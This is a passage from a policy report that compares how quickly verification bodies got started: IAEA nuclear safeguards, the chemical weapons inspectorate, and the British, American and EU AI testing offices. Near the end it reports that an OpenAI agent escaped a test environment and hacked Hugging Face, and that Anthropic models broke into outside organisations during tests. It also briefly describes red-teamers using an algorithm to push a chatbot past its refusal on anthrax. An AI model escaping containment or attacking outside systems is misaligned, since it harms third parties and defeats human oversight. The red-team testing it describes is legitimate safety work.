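In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad and defended the attack partly by questioning whether IAEA inspectors would detect a weapons effort there. The agency rejected the criticism, and its board and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards under the NPT, and inspectors continued to visit its declared facilities.

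On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and put the head of the IAEA in charge of verifying this, with help from a special UN commission. Inspectors soon found a large programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at sites the IAEA was already inspecting, in buildings next to the ones it checked, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

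In 1990 Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors could verify the material it had declared without knowing what it had left out. Von Knebel writes that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of the time, but that is true only of the checks inspectors were making.

The main reason was the compromise of 1971, which limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants and gave the agency little information about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country. A larger inspectorate under the same rules would mostly have inspected the same places more often. GAO had told Congress in 1975 that the agency had no authority to search for undeclared facilities.

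INFCIRC/153 gave the agency "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards applied to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, and it allowed special inspections beyond declared sites. Carlson and colleagues explain that in the 1970s the agency considered the possibility of a wholly secret programme, but concluded that inspectors had no technical means of detecting one and that no government would accept international police "roaming around in sovereign States". It expected national intelligence services to notice such a programme and warn it.

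The first of those reasons, capacity, soon proved important in North Korea. Inspectors there used environmental sampling, which can reveal past nuclear work from tiny traces of material. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* calls the results incontrovertible evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium without declaring it. The agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, four years before the agency had a new legal instrument. Better methods could therefore detect undeclared work under the old rules, at least where inspectors had access to the right place. In Iraq, inspectors did not regularly use these methods and lacked routine access to the relevant buildings. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the agency's own practice needed to improve, but conclude that the safeguards system itself was the bigger limitation.

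### Six years to write the remedy

The agency made the easiest changes quickly. Its staff sent the board a first set of proposals by October 1991. In February 1992, ten months after the Security Council's resolution, the board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and required states to provide the designs of new facilities earlier. A year later the board endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment.

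Wider access took much longer. In December 1993 the agency launched Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to test new techniques and work out their costs and legal basis. By June 1995 its staff had divided the proposals into measures the agency could already take and measures that needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated the second group between July 1996 and April 1997. On 15 May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, just over six years after the Security Council's resolution.

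A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, including some work that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter every building on a nuclear site and can seek access elsewhere to resolve a question or inconsistency. They can also take environmental samples at locations outside declared facilities.

Some of the six years went to argument, but the agency also ran field trials and consulted governments at almost every stage. Mayhew thinks this gave the governments a sense of ownership. Rosenthal and colleagues also point to unusually favourable politics. Iraq had just lost a war and could not obstruct the negotiations, the United States pushed hard for an agreement, and the nuclear-armed states agreed to accept at least some of the measures themselves.

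The protocol was voluntary, so the agency again had to wait for each government. By March 2009, almost 12 years after the board approved it, 85 of the treaty's 186 members without nuclear weapons had brought a protocol into force. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico had not, though each had more than one nuclear facility. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) found that the agency had strengthened its safeguards but still had weaknesses to correct.

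### The four milestones

| Milestone | Event | From signature, 1 July 1968 | From entry into force, 5 March 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | First national agreement under the treaty takes effect, in Finland, 1972 | About 44 months | About 24 months |
| First core act | First inspection under such an agreement, probably later in 1972 | Under 54 months | Under 34 months |
| Full workload | Agreements with the Euratom states and Japan both in force, 2 December 1977 | 113 months | 93 months |
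| | Terms for important Euratom plants settled, March 1979 | 128 months | 108 months |
| | Model protocol for finding undeclared activities, May 1997 at the earliest | Almost 29 years | 27 years |
| Independent verdict | GAO's audit, July 1975: effectiveness unknown | 84 months | 64 months |
| | GAO's testimony, December 1981: substantial improvements needed | 161 months | 141 months |

The International Atomic Energy Agency gained no right to enter any country when the treaty took effect in March 1970, so that date is not the legal start. Both early milestones also depended on the agency already being almost 13 years old by then and having inspected reactors for about eight years.

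GAO's 1975 audit counts as the first assessment of the IAEA's safeguards, but it came before the agency had taken on the Euratom countries and Japan. The 1981 testimony better shows how the agency handled its full list of declared plants. Neither could test whether inspectors would discover a hidden programme. The agency failed that test in Iraq in 1991, almost 23 years after the treaty opened for signature.

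## The chemical weapons inspectorate after 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and requires members to destroy any they have, obliges every member to admit inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), unlike the IAEA, therefore did not have to negotiate access with each country before inspecting. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and inspections began in June. Measured from entry into force, this was the fastest start of the five agencies, but the convention had opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and a preparatory commission had been at work since the following month.

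### Four years of preparation

The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW had 162 member states, which took every decision by consensus. The budgets listed in its *Final Report* (1997) total almost 146 million Dutch guilders, or about $73 million at two guilders to the dollar.

The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, and for most of this time nobody knew when that would be. The commission therefore planned in two stages. In the first, up to 123 staff drafted procedures and bought equipment. The 65th ratification, on 31 October 1996, released a second budget and another 106 posts. The two-stage plan let the commission put off much of its hiring until it had a firm date, but 180 days was too short to finish hiring. On 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before the convention took effect, it had filled 175 of its 229 posts.

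More than two dozen expert groups worked on questions such as how to inspect each kind of site, protect inspectors' health and keep companies' secrets. The commission bought about 15,000 pieces of equipment and asked several governments to check the major ones against its specifications. In September 1996 it opened a laboratory and equipment store near The Hague.

Few of the first inspectors had any experience of chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004). The commission therefore relied on the few governments that had such experience or ran programmes to protect against the weapons. In January 1997, 148 trainees began a 20-week course, which was held at 24 locations in 14 countries, according to OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The course ended on 20 May, three weeks after the convention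 took effect.

Of the 148 trainees, 135 passed, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Only citizens of member states could serve as inspectors, and 24 of the 135 came from countries that had not yet ratified the convention. The OPCW began with 111 inspectors and hired 14 of the other 24 later in the year. The 111 included 42 industrial chemists and production technologists, 29 weapons specialists and 17 analytical chemists.

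Feakes (1999), a researcher who had spent 16 months working in the OPCW's secretariat, put the average cost of training an inspector at about 97,560 guilders, or nearly $49,000, in *The Future BTWC Organisation*. In 2004 the OPCW cut the course to seven weeks for another group, mainly to save money. It could do this because the new inspectors would join teams with experienced members, which had not existed in 1997.

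The commission's final report also lists 63 unresolved items, including the 1997 budget, the list of approved equipment and who would pay for checking that weapons had been destroyed. Governments had not agreed on procedures for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another, or, in some cases, on what counted as a chemical weapon. The list was probably so long partly because the consensus rule let any government block a decision.

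Members settled the budget and the equipment list at their first conference in May 1997, within a month of the treaty taking effect. They did not agree on a formula for sharing inspection costs until the autumn of 1998, and in 2003 they still had no agreed rules for protecting samples sent to outside laboratories.

### The first inspection campaign

Between June and December 1997, inspectors completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. They worked 7,565 inspector days, 77 per cent of them in the United States, the only member then destroying its chemical weapons. Monitoring that destruction took 61 per cent of all inspector days. Inspectors were permanently present at three American destruction plants, and each change of team there counted as another inspection.

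The OPCW inspected weapons sites first. It inspected all 34 declared weapons factories on time, and by mid-November 1997 it had also made first visits to 26 weapons stores and 24 facilities that handled the most dangerous chemicals. By mid-February 1998 it had covered every declared weapons-related site in the convention's original member states (Leklem, 1998, *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*).

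Inspections of ordinary chemical plants began later. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with few or no permitted uses, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk and are produced on a large scale. Inspectors first visited a Schedule 2 plant in mid-November 1997 and had inspected four by the end of the year. They inspected no Schedule 3 plants in 1997.

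The secretariat doubled its staff to 350 during those first months, and a second training course helped raise the number of inspectors to 205 by the end of 1998. According to Feakes, the inspectors needed about 20,000 visas from 87 governments, and a planning centre with 21 staff worked in shifts around the clock to support them. He thought the organisation sometimes seemed to be "still trying to catch up with itself".

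The OPCW finished 1997 with 36 million guilders of its first budget of 89 million unspent, partly because nobody had known what inspections would cost. Many members also paid late, so it postponed hiring and buying equipment. When the money arrived in the autumn, it had too few recruitment and purchasing staff to use it. Meanwhile, the inspectors it had were on site at a rate of 117 days a year, close to the 120 that its health and safety staff recommended.

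These first inspections also tested less than one would expect from their number. Inspectors took no analytical equipment with them in 1997, when the OPCW was still modifying and testing its main instrument for identifying chemicals. To have a sample analysed at a weapons site, they had to use the host government's equipment. Hosts also restricted the use of approved inspection equipment in 37 inspections, which made the work slower and harder. Inspectors nevertheless rated their hosts' cooperation as above average in more than 90 per cent of cases.

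### Waiting for declarations

Routine inspections could cover only the sites governments had declared, just as a compute-cap body would depend on declarations of data centres. Members had 30 days to file their declarations, but only 31 of the 87 states that owed one at that point (36 per cent) met the deadline. By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 members (about 70 per cent) had filed, and many of their declarations were incomplete.

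The proportion of members that had filed declarations did not improve for some time, because new members kept joining. The OPCW had received 84 declarations in November 1998, and by December it had 121 members. The OPCW ran workshops and regional seminars for officials who did not know how to prepare a declaration. At the end of 1999, 34 members had still not filed, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Annual Report Cites Progress, Problems*. A year later, only five had not. Clearing most of the backlog took more than three years.

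The industrial declarations that did arrive listed far fewer plants than the OPCW had planned for:

| Type of plant | Assumed in the 1997 budget | Declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 950 | 265 |
| Schedule 3 | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Members disagreed about the reason. Some blamed missing and incomplete declarations, while others suspected that governments had failed to identify all the companies that processed or used the listed chemicals. Later figures suggest that the original assumptions were much too high. In July 2002, when nearly every member had filed, declared sites of all kinds totaled 5,066, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002).

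The OPCW also had trouble processing the declarations it received. It had expected to handle them electronically, but security auditors found problems with the system, so staff had to copy and file everything on paper. By October 1998 they had received 24,357 pages, 93 per cent of which governments had marked as confidential, and the electronic system was still awaiting final certification.

Checking one declaration against another was difficult too. When a company exports a listed chemical, the exporting and importing countries should both report the shipment. In 1997 the secretariat could not reconcile about 91 per cent of declared Schedule 2 transfers, so a mismatch was poor evidence of cheating. Some of the figures differed by a factor of ten or more.

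### The delay in the United States

The United States took up most of the inspectors' time and was also one of the countries delaying their work. The declaration it filed in May 1997 left out its commercial chemical plants because Congress had not yet passed the law that would apply the convention to private companies.

The Senate passed a version that month. In November the House attached it to a bill imposing sanctions on Russian firms that had helped Iran's missile programme. The Clinton administration wanted to tighten Russian export controls without sanctions, and the Senate delayed the combined bill. Congress put the chemical weapons provisions into a large spending act, which became law in October 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was almost 18 months after the convention took effect.

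Even then, inspections could not begin immediately. President Bill Clinton did not designate the State Department as the national authority for the convention until June 1999. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000, about three years after entry into force and more than seven years after the convention opened for signature. A larger or better-trained inspectorate could not have shortened this delay.

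The delay also had effects abroad. Leklem wrote in April 1998 that several countries had reportedly resisted pressure to ratify sooner because the United States had not met its own obligations. American officials suspected that India had left nerve-agent work out of its declaration, and that Iran, which had not yet declared its chemical weapons activities, had a stockpile. But they were in a weak position to press either government. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, warned that members would not tolerate the situation indefinitely.

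The law also contains exceptions that the convention does not. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples outside the country for analysis. Administration officials told Leklem that they disliked such provisions but thought them unlikely to be used. Critics worried that other governments would copy them.

### The shortfall of 2001

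In 2001 the OPCW planned 293 inspections and carried out 200. Most of the missed inspections were at chemical plants. Inspectors completed 75 of the 132 planned industry inspections (57 per cent) and 125 of the 161 planned at weapons-related sites (78 per cent). Countries with chemical weapons had to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting their weapons sites, but industry inspections came out of its general budget, so the OPCW cut those when money was short.

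GAO blamed poor budgeting. The OPCW counted on contributions from 30 members that had not paid for at least two years. It underestimated staff costs, which rose after it upgraded many posts in 1999. It also overestimated reimbursements, because it relied on governments' own forecasts of how fast they would destroy their weapons. According to the US State Department, those forecasts overstated the work by 30 per cent or more.

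The OPCW itself said it had reduced inspections because of financial difficulties and to avoid a deficit. In its 2003 paper it gave a fuller list of reasons why the number of inspections had differed from its plans since 1997, including late declarations, changes to destruction programmes and, from 2000, a lack of money. It pointed out that when a destruction plant fell behind schedule, it could not always move the inspectors assigned there to other work.

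Member governments deserve more of the blame than either explanation gives them. Kelle (2001), in *Implementation on a Low Flame*, reported that by the end of April 2001, 60 of the 143 members had paid nothing towards that year's budget. The United States and Russia together owed more than 80 per cent of the overdue reimbursements. The secretariat first asked for a 24 per cent budget increase for 2002, then reduced its request to 4.3 per cent. It got 2.8 per cent at the United States' insistence, a cut after inflation.

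GAO's figures show that the OPCW's shortfall in reimbursements for inspections came more from overestimating what it would bill than from late payment. From 1997 to 2001 it expected about $23.5 million but billed only $15.1 million, of which it had collected $12.1 million by the end of 2001. Late payment still caused a cash shortage. Kelle explains that surpluses elsewhere in the budget had covered the forecasting gap in earlier years. Those surpluses disappeared once the organisation was spending the money on its other activities.

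The shortage continued into 2002. By late June the OPCW had completed 90 of the 264 inspections planned for the year, and it probably finished with a little over 200, judging by its running totals. It also froze hiring. In April, members voted to remove Bustani after the United States and others accused him of mismanagement and of trying to interfere with UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

### The 2003 review

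The convention's members held its first formal review from 28 April to 9 May 2003. In its paper for the review, the secretariat concluded that the OPCW had "established the capability to plan and conduct on-site inspections". By the end of 2002 the OPCW had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries, without a serious injury or a breach of confidentiality at a site. It had 173 full-time inspectors, fewer than in 1998, but considered that enough for its current work.

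The secretariat was judging itself, but it admitted several weaknesses. Much of the equipment bought in 1997 and 1998 was wearing out, and the OPCW could not afford to replace it all. Inspectors had routinely used their own analytical instruments at only one destruction plant, in India, and had used them in only one industry inspection. In one exercise, a sample sat at a country's point of entry for more than 15 months. The OPCW tried again in early 2003 and sent staff with the samples, but the process still took longer than the hoped-for 20 days.

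No member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Routine inspections check declared sites, while a challenge inspection lets inspectors go wherever a member suspects a violation. Challenge inspections were the convention's main safeguard against a government hiding a weapons programme from inspectors, as Iraq had done with the IAEA.

The OPCW listed 12 exercises held between 1998 and 2002 to practise challenge inspections, but some were only call-outs or tabletop discussions, and four of the others involved no more than four inspectors. The largest field exercise involved 42. A real challenge inspection might require the OPCW to move up to 50 people and several tonnes of equipment at short notice. The secretariat could prepare the equipment within 24 hours but doubted that it could find enough seats on commercial flights. It could charter aircraft instead, but 52 members had not provided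 the standing clearance number that the OPCW needed to fly them in.

The secretariat was confident that its inspectors could do the job once they reached the site. The exercises give that claim some support, but the hosts had all volunteered, so the exercises could not test whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in, or whether the inspectors would find what it was hiding. They also could not test whether any member would be willing to accuse another, and the OPCW could not start this kind of inspection unless a government requested it.

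### The four milestones

| Milestone | Event | From signature, 13 January 1993 | From entry into force, 29 April 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | The convention enters into force, 29 April 1997 | 51½ months | 0 |
| First core act | First inspections, June 1997 | About 53 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Full workload | All declared weapons-related sites in the original member states inspected, mid-February 1998 | 61 months | 9½ months |
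| | Inspections of US chemical plants begin, May 2000 | About 88 months | About 36 months |
| | Full planned programme of inspections, not reached by the end of 2002 | More than 119 months | More than 68 months |
| Independent verdict | GAO's audit, 24 October 2002: weak budgeting, too few inspections | 117 months | 66 months |

The verdict is the entry with the weakest evidence. GAO had intended to review the whole organisation, but OPCW and State Department officials restricted its access when its auditors visited The Hague in May 2002. The auditors could not meet the people who ran the inspections, and GAO said it could not determine how the cuts had affected the convention. The State Department disputed that GAO had needed to narrow its review. Either way, the audit shows that the OPCW could not pay for all the inspections it planned, but not how good its inspections were. The secretariat's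 more favourable assessment six months later does address their quality, but it was not independent.

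## Government AI offices and institutes created since 2023

Since 2023, several governments have set up small bodies to test or regulate advanced AI, and these are the closest precedents for an AI regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US centre that evaluates AI models, can test a system before release only if its developer agrees. The European Commission's AI Office has only been able to compel developers to cooperate since 2 August 2026.

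No law created the British or American body, so the count for each starts on the day its government announced it. The count for the European office starts on 13 June 2024, when the EU's institutions signed the AI Act.

### Britain builds a testing team

The British government announced an AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By his account, the department that housed the taskforce then had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. By September he had recruited senior academics from Oxford and Cambridge and signed up outside organisations to help with testing.

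On 2 November 2023 the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and said it would not be a regulator. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit towards national security and crime. By 2026 the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff.

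The institute could recruit from AI companies partly because it could pay more than ordinary civil service salaries. Its advertisements have offered technical staff up to £145,000 a year, combining a normal government salary with a large allowance for scarce skills. It says its "unique structure within the government" lets it work like a startup. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

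The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. That places the first tests around the end of 2023, about eight months after the government announced the taskforce. The institute published its first results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement, without naming the five models it had tested. The same month it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

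In June 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the institute a new model to test before release. This was 14 months after the announcement, and it is the closest the institute has come to the work of a licensing agency, though Anthropic could have released the model whatever the testers found.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 visit to the AI Security Institute, where four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose. The institute also studies how to keep AI systems under human control, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing more of its evaluation software. In a job advertisement that August, it called itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI.

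The British institute's funding is large compared with the American centre's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain.

Testing more than 30 systems in two years works out to about 15 a year, roughly what a US licensing agency might face if five leading laboratories each submitted three models a year. That number of tests looks manageable for a team of this size. But a licensing decision takes more work than a test report, because the agency has to set a pass mark and may have to defend a refusal in court.

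### The United States changes names and directors

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. In November 2024, 12½ months after the US announcement, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model.

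The Americans therefore took about as long as the British to publish a first evaluation, with far less money. But they could draw on the British team's experience, so this doesn't prove that $10 million is enough to build an evaluator without such help.

Kelly left in February 2025, after the change of administration. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the changes as continuing the institute's core mission. By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

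The list of tasks changed more than the testing did. On NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's jobs include:

- evaluating American systems for risks to national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- assessing the systems of foreign adversaries, including possible backdoors
- helping industry to write voluntary standards
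- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

The American list does not include loss of human control over AI, which the EU names as one of the risks its developers must address. The list's wording leaves room for other risks, but a centre this small probably can't do much beyond its named priorities.

Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* reports that the centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, however, NIST put the centre's current budget at $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in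 law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre could benefit from more resources.

Leadership changes did more visible damage in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned three months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping that job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

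The centre also published less. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Congress asked further questions in August. The centre did still publish some work. Its website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, and in November it asked for comments on draft guidance (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Three years after its founding, the centre was still working out how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

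### A classified job for another agency

The biggest new testing job of 2026 went mainly to other agencies. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, helps set a secret threshold and decides which models exceed it, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The government asks participating developers to give it those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

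Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework by 4 August. Nine weeks is fast, but the NSA already had staff with security clearances and long experience of hacking, so the timing is weak evidence of how quickly a new agency could do the same work. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, though it concedes that this would take extra time and money.

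None of this amounts to AI licensing. According to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government, the order rules out any new requirement for a licence or prior approval. The companies' September accord with the White House was also voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that by then officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. On the evidence up to November, the changes of 2025 and 2026 left the centre able to test models but made it a weaker base for a regulator,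 which would need steady leadership and a public record of its judgements.

### Europe phases in its powers

The European Commission decided to create its AI Office on 24 January 2024, more than six months before the AI Act took effect, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Commission built the office around an existing group of its officials, so it is not a wholly new agency. The office is still part of a Commission department, which makes its spending hard to compare with the British and American budgets.

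The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It imposes extra ones on the developers of the most advanced models, who must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These rules took effect in stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
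| 2 August 2026 | The Commission may enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses of AI |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates are later than in the original Act. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus made it law, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. One reason for the proposal was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

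For a year, developers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. During that time the office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", discussing with developers how they were assessing and reducing risks. It still prefers to start with these dialogues and to use its powers if the talks fail.

Access to models during that year depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model that had raised fears about cyberattacks. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the office would ensure it got access if needed once its powers began. By June Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero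 Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Who does the work in Brussels

In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people. It had reached that number by June 2026, two months before enforcement began, but most of the staff do work other than enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's count of 145 people in six teams at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

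Other counts differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. All three figures are well under half the number of technical staff at the British institute, which has no enforcement powers.

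Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the office, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote prematurely on 31 July that the EU was adding the 38 people. The compliance and safety teams together had 72 people. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

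The office has tried to make up some of the difference with outside help. It invited contractors to bid for work on safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises it, but the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National regulators, who enforce much of the rest of the Act, were further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their contact points, which were due in August 2025, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

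### The first use of the powers

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and the developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Like the chemical weapons inspectorate, the office had prepared before its powers began, and both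 started quickly.

By then the office had a difficult case. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed soon after that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog.

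According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

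The Act may not cover what happened. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts models still in testing outside the office's authority. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the law needed updating. If these lawyers are right, more staff would not help with this type of incident, just as extra nuclear inspectors would not have helped in Iraq.

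In the cases made public by late November, the office had only requested information. In an open letter that month, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, had told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and four of those months had passed by early December.

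### Testing without licensing

The British and American records support the claim that a government can build a team able to test advanced AI in about a year. Both governments published evaluations within 13 months of announcing a body. Britain had £100 million, generous pay and the prime minister's support. The United States had much less money but worked with the British on its first published evaluation. The leading developers were willing to cooperate in both countries.

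Companies' willingness to share their models limits what one can infer from these tests. Nguyen and Tabassi, who both used to advise US agencies on AI, and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They also write that "no institution, public or private, has done frontier evaluation at scale". Britain's testing of 30 systems is some evidence against that claim, but testing a model that a company has agreed to share is different from checking every model that a law covers.

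By late November 2026, none of the three bodies had publicly blocked a model's release, forced an unwilling developer to open a model to testing, or collected a fine. The first two have no power to do these things. The European office does, but it has not yet used its main penalties and orders, and no court has ruled on how far they extend.

The European timetable is also a reason not to read too much into the one-year figure. The British team had been testing models for more than two and a half years by the time the Commission gained the power to demand access to one. Brussels spent that time on legal drafting, negotiation and a deliberate grace period, while also hiring staff. A new licensing law would probably face some of the same delay even if the testers were ready.

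### The four milestones

| Milestone | Britain, from 24 April 2023 | United States, from 1 November 2023 | European Union, from 13 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | Not reached: no powers over developers | Not reached: no powers over developers | 2 August 2026, about 25½ months |
| First core act | First tests around the end of 2023, about 8 months; first results published May 2024, 13 months | First evaluation published November 2024, 12½ months | First formal information requests, 24 August 2026, about 26 months; no compelled evaluation or fine made public by late November |
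| Full workload | Not reached: tests only what developers share | Not reached: tests only what developers share | Not reached; August 2027 at the earliest |
| Independent verdict | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The first core act in Britain and the United States is a voluntary test, so those figures are not comparable with the time an older agency took to issue its first licence or carry out its first compulsory inspection. The European figure is more comparable, but it measures the time to a request for documents, which is the mildest of the office's powers. Counting from the January 2024 decision to create the office would add almost five months to both European times.

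Outsiders have assessed the budgets and staffing of these bodies, and Congress has questioned the American centre's silence. Neither counts as the fourth milestone, because nobody has yet published an independent audit of whether any of the three can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

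## What made some agencies ready sooner than others

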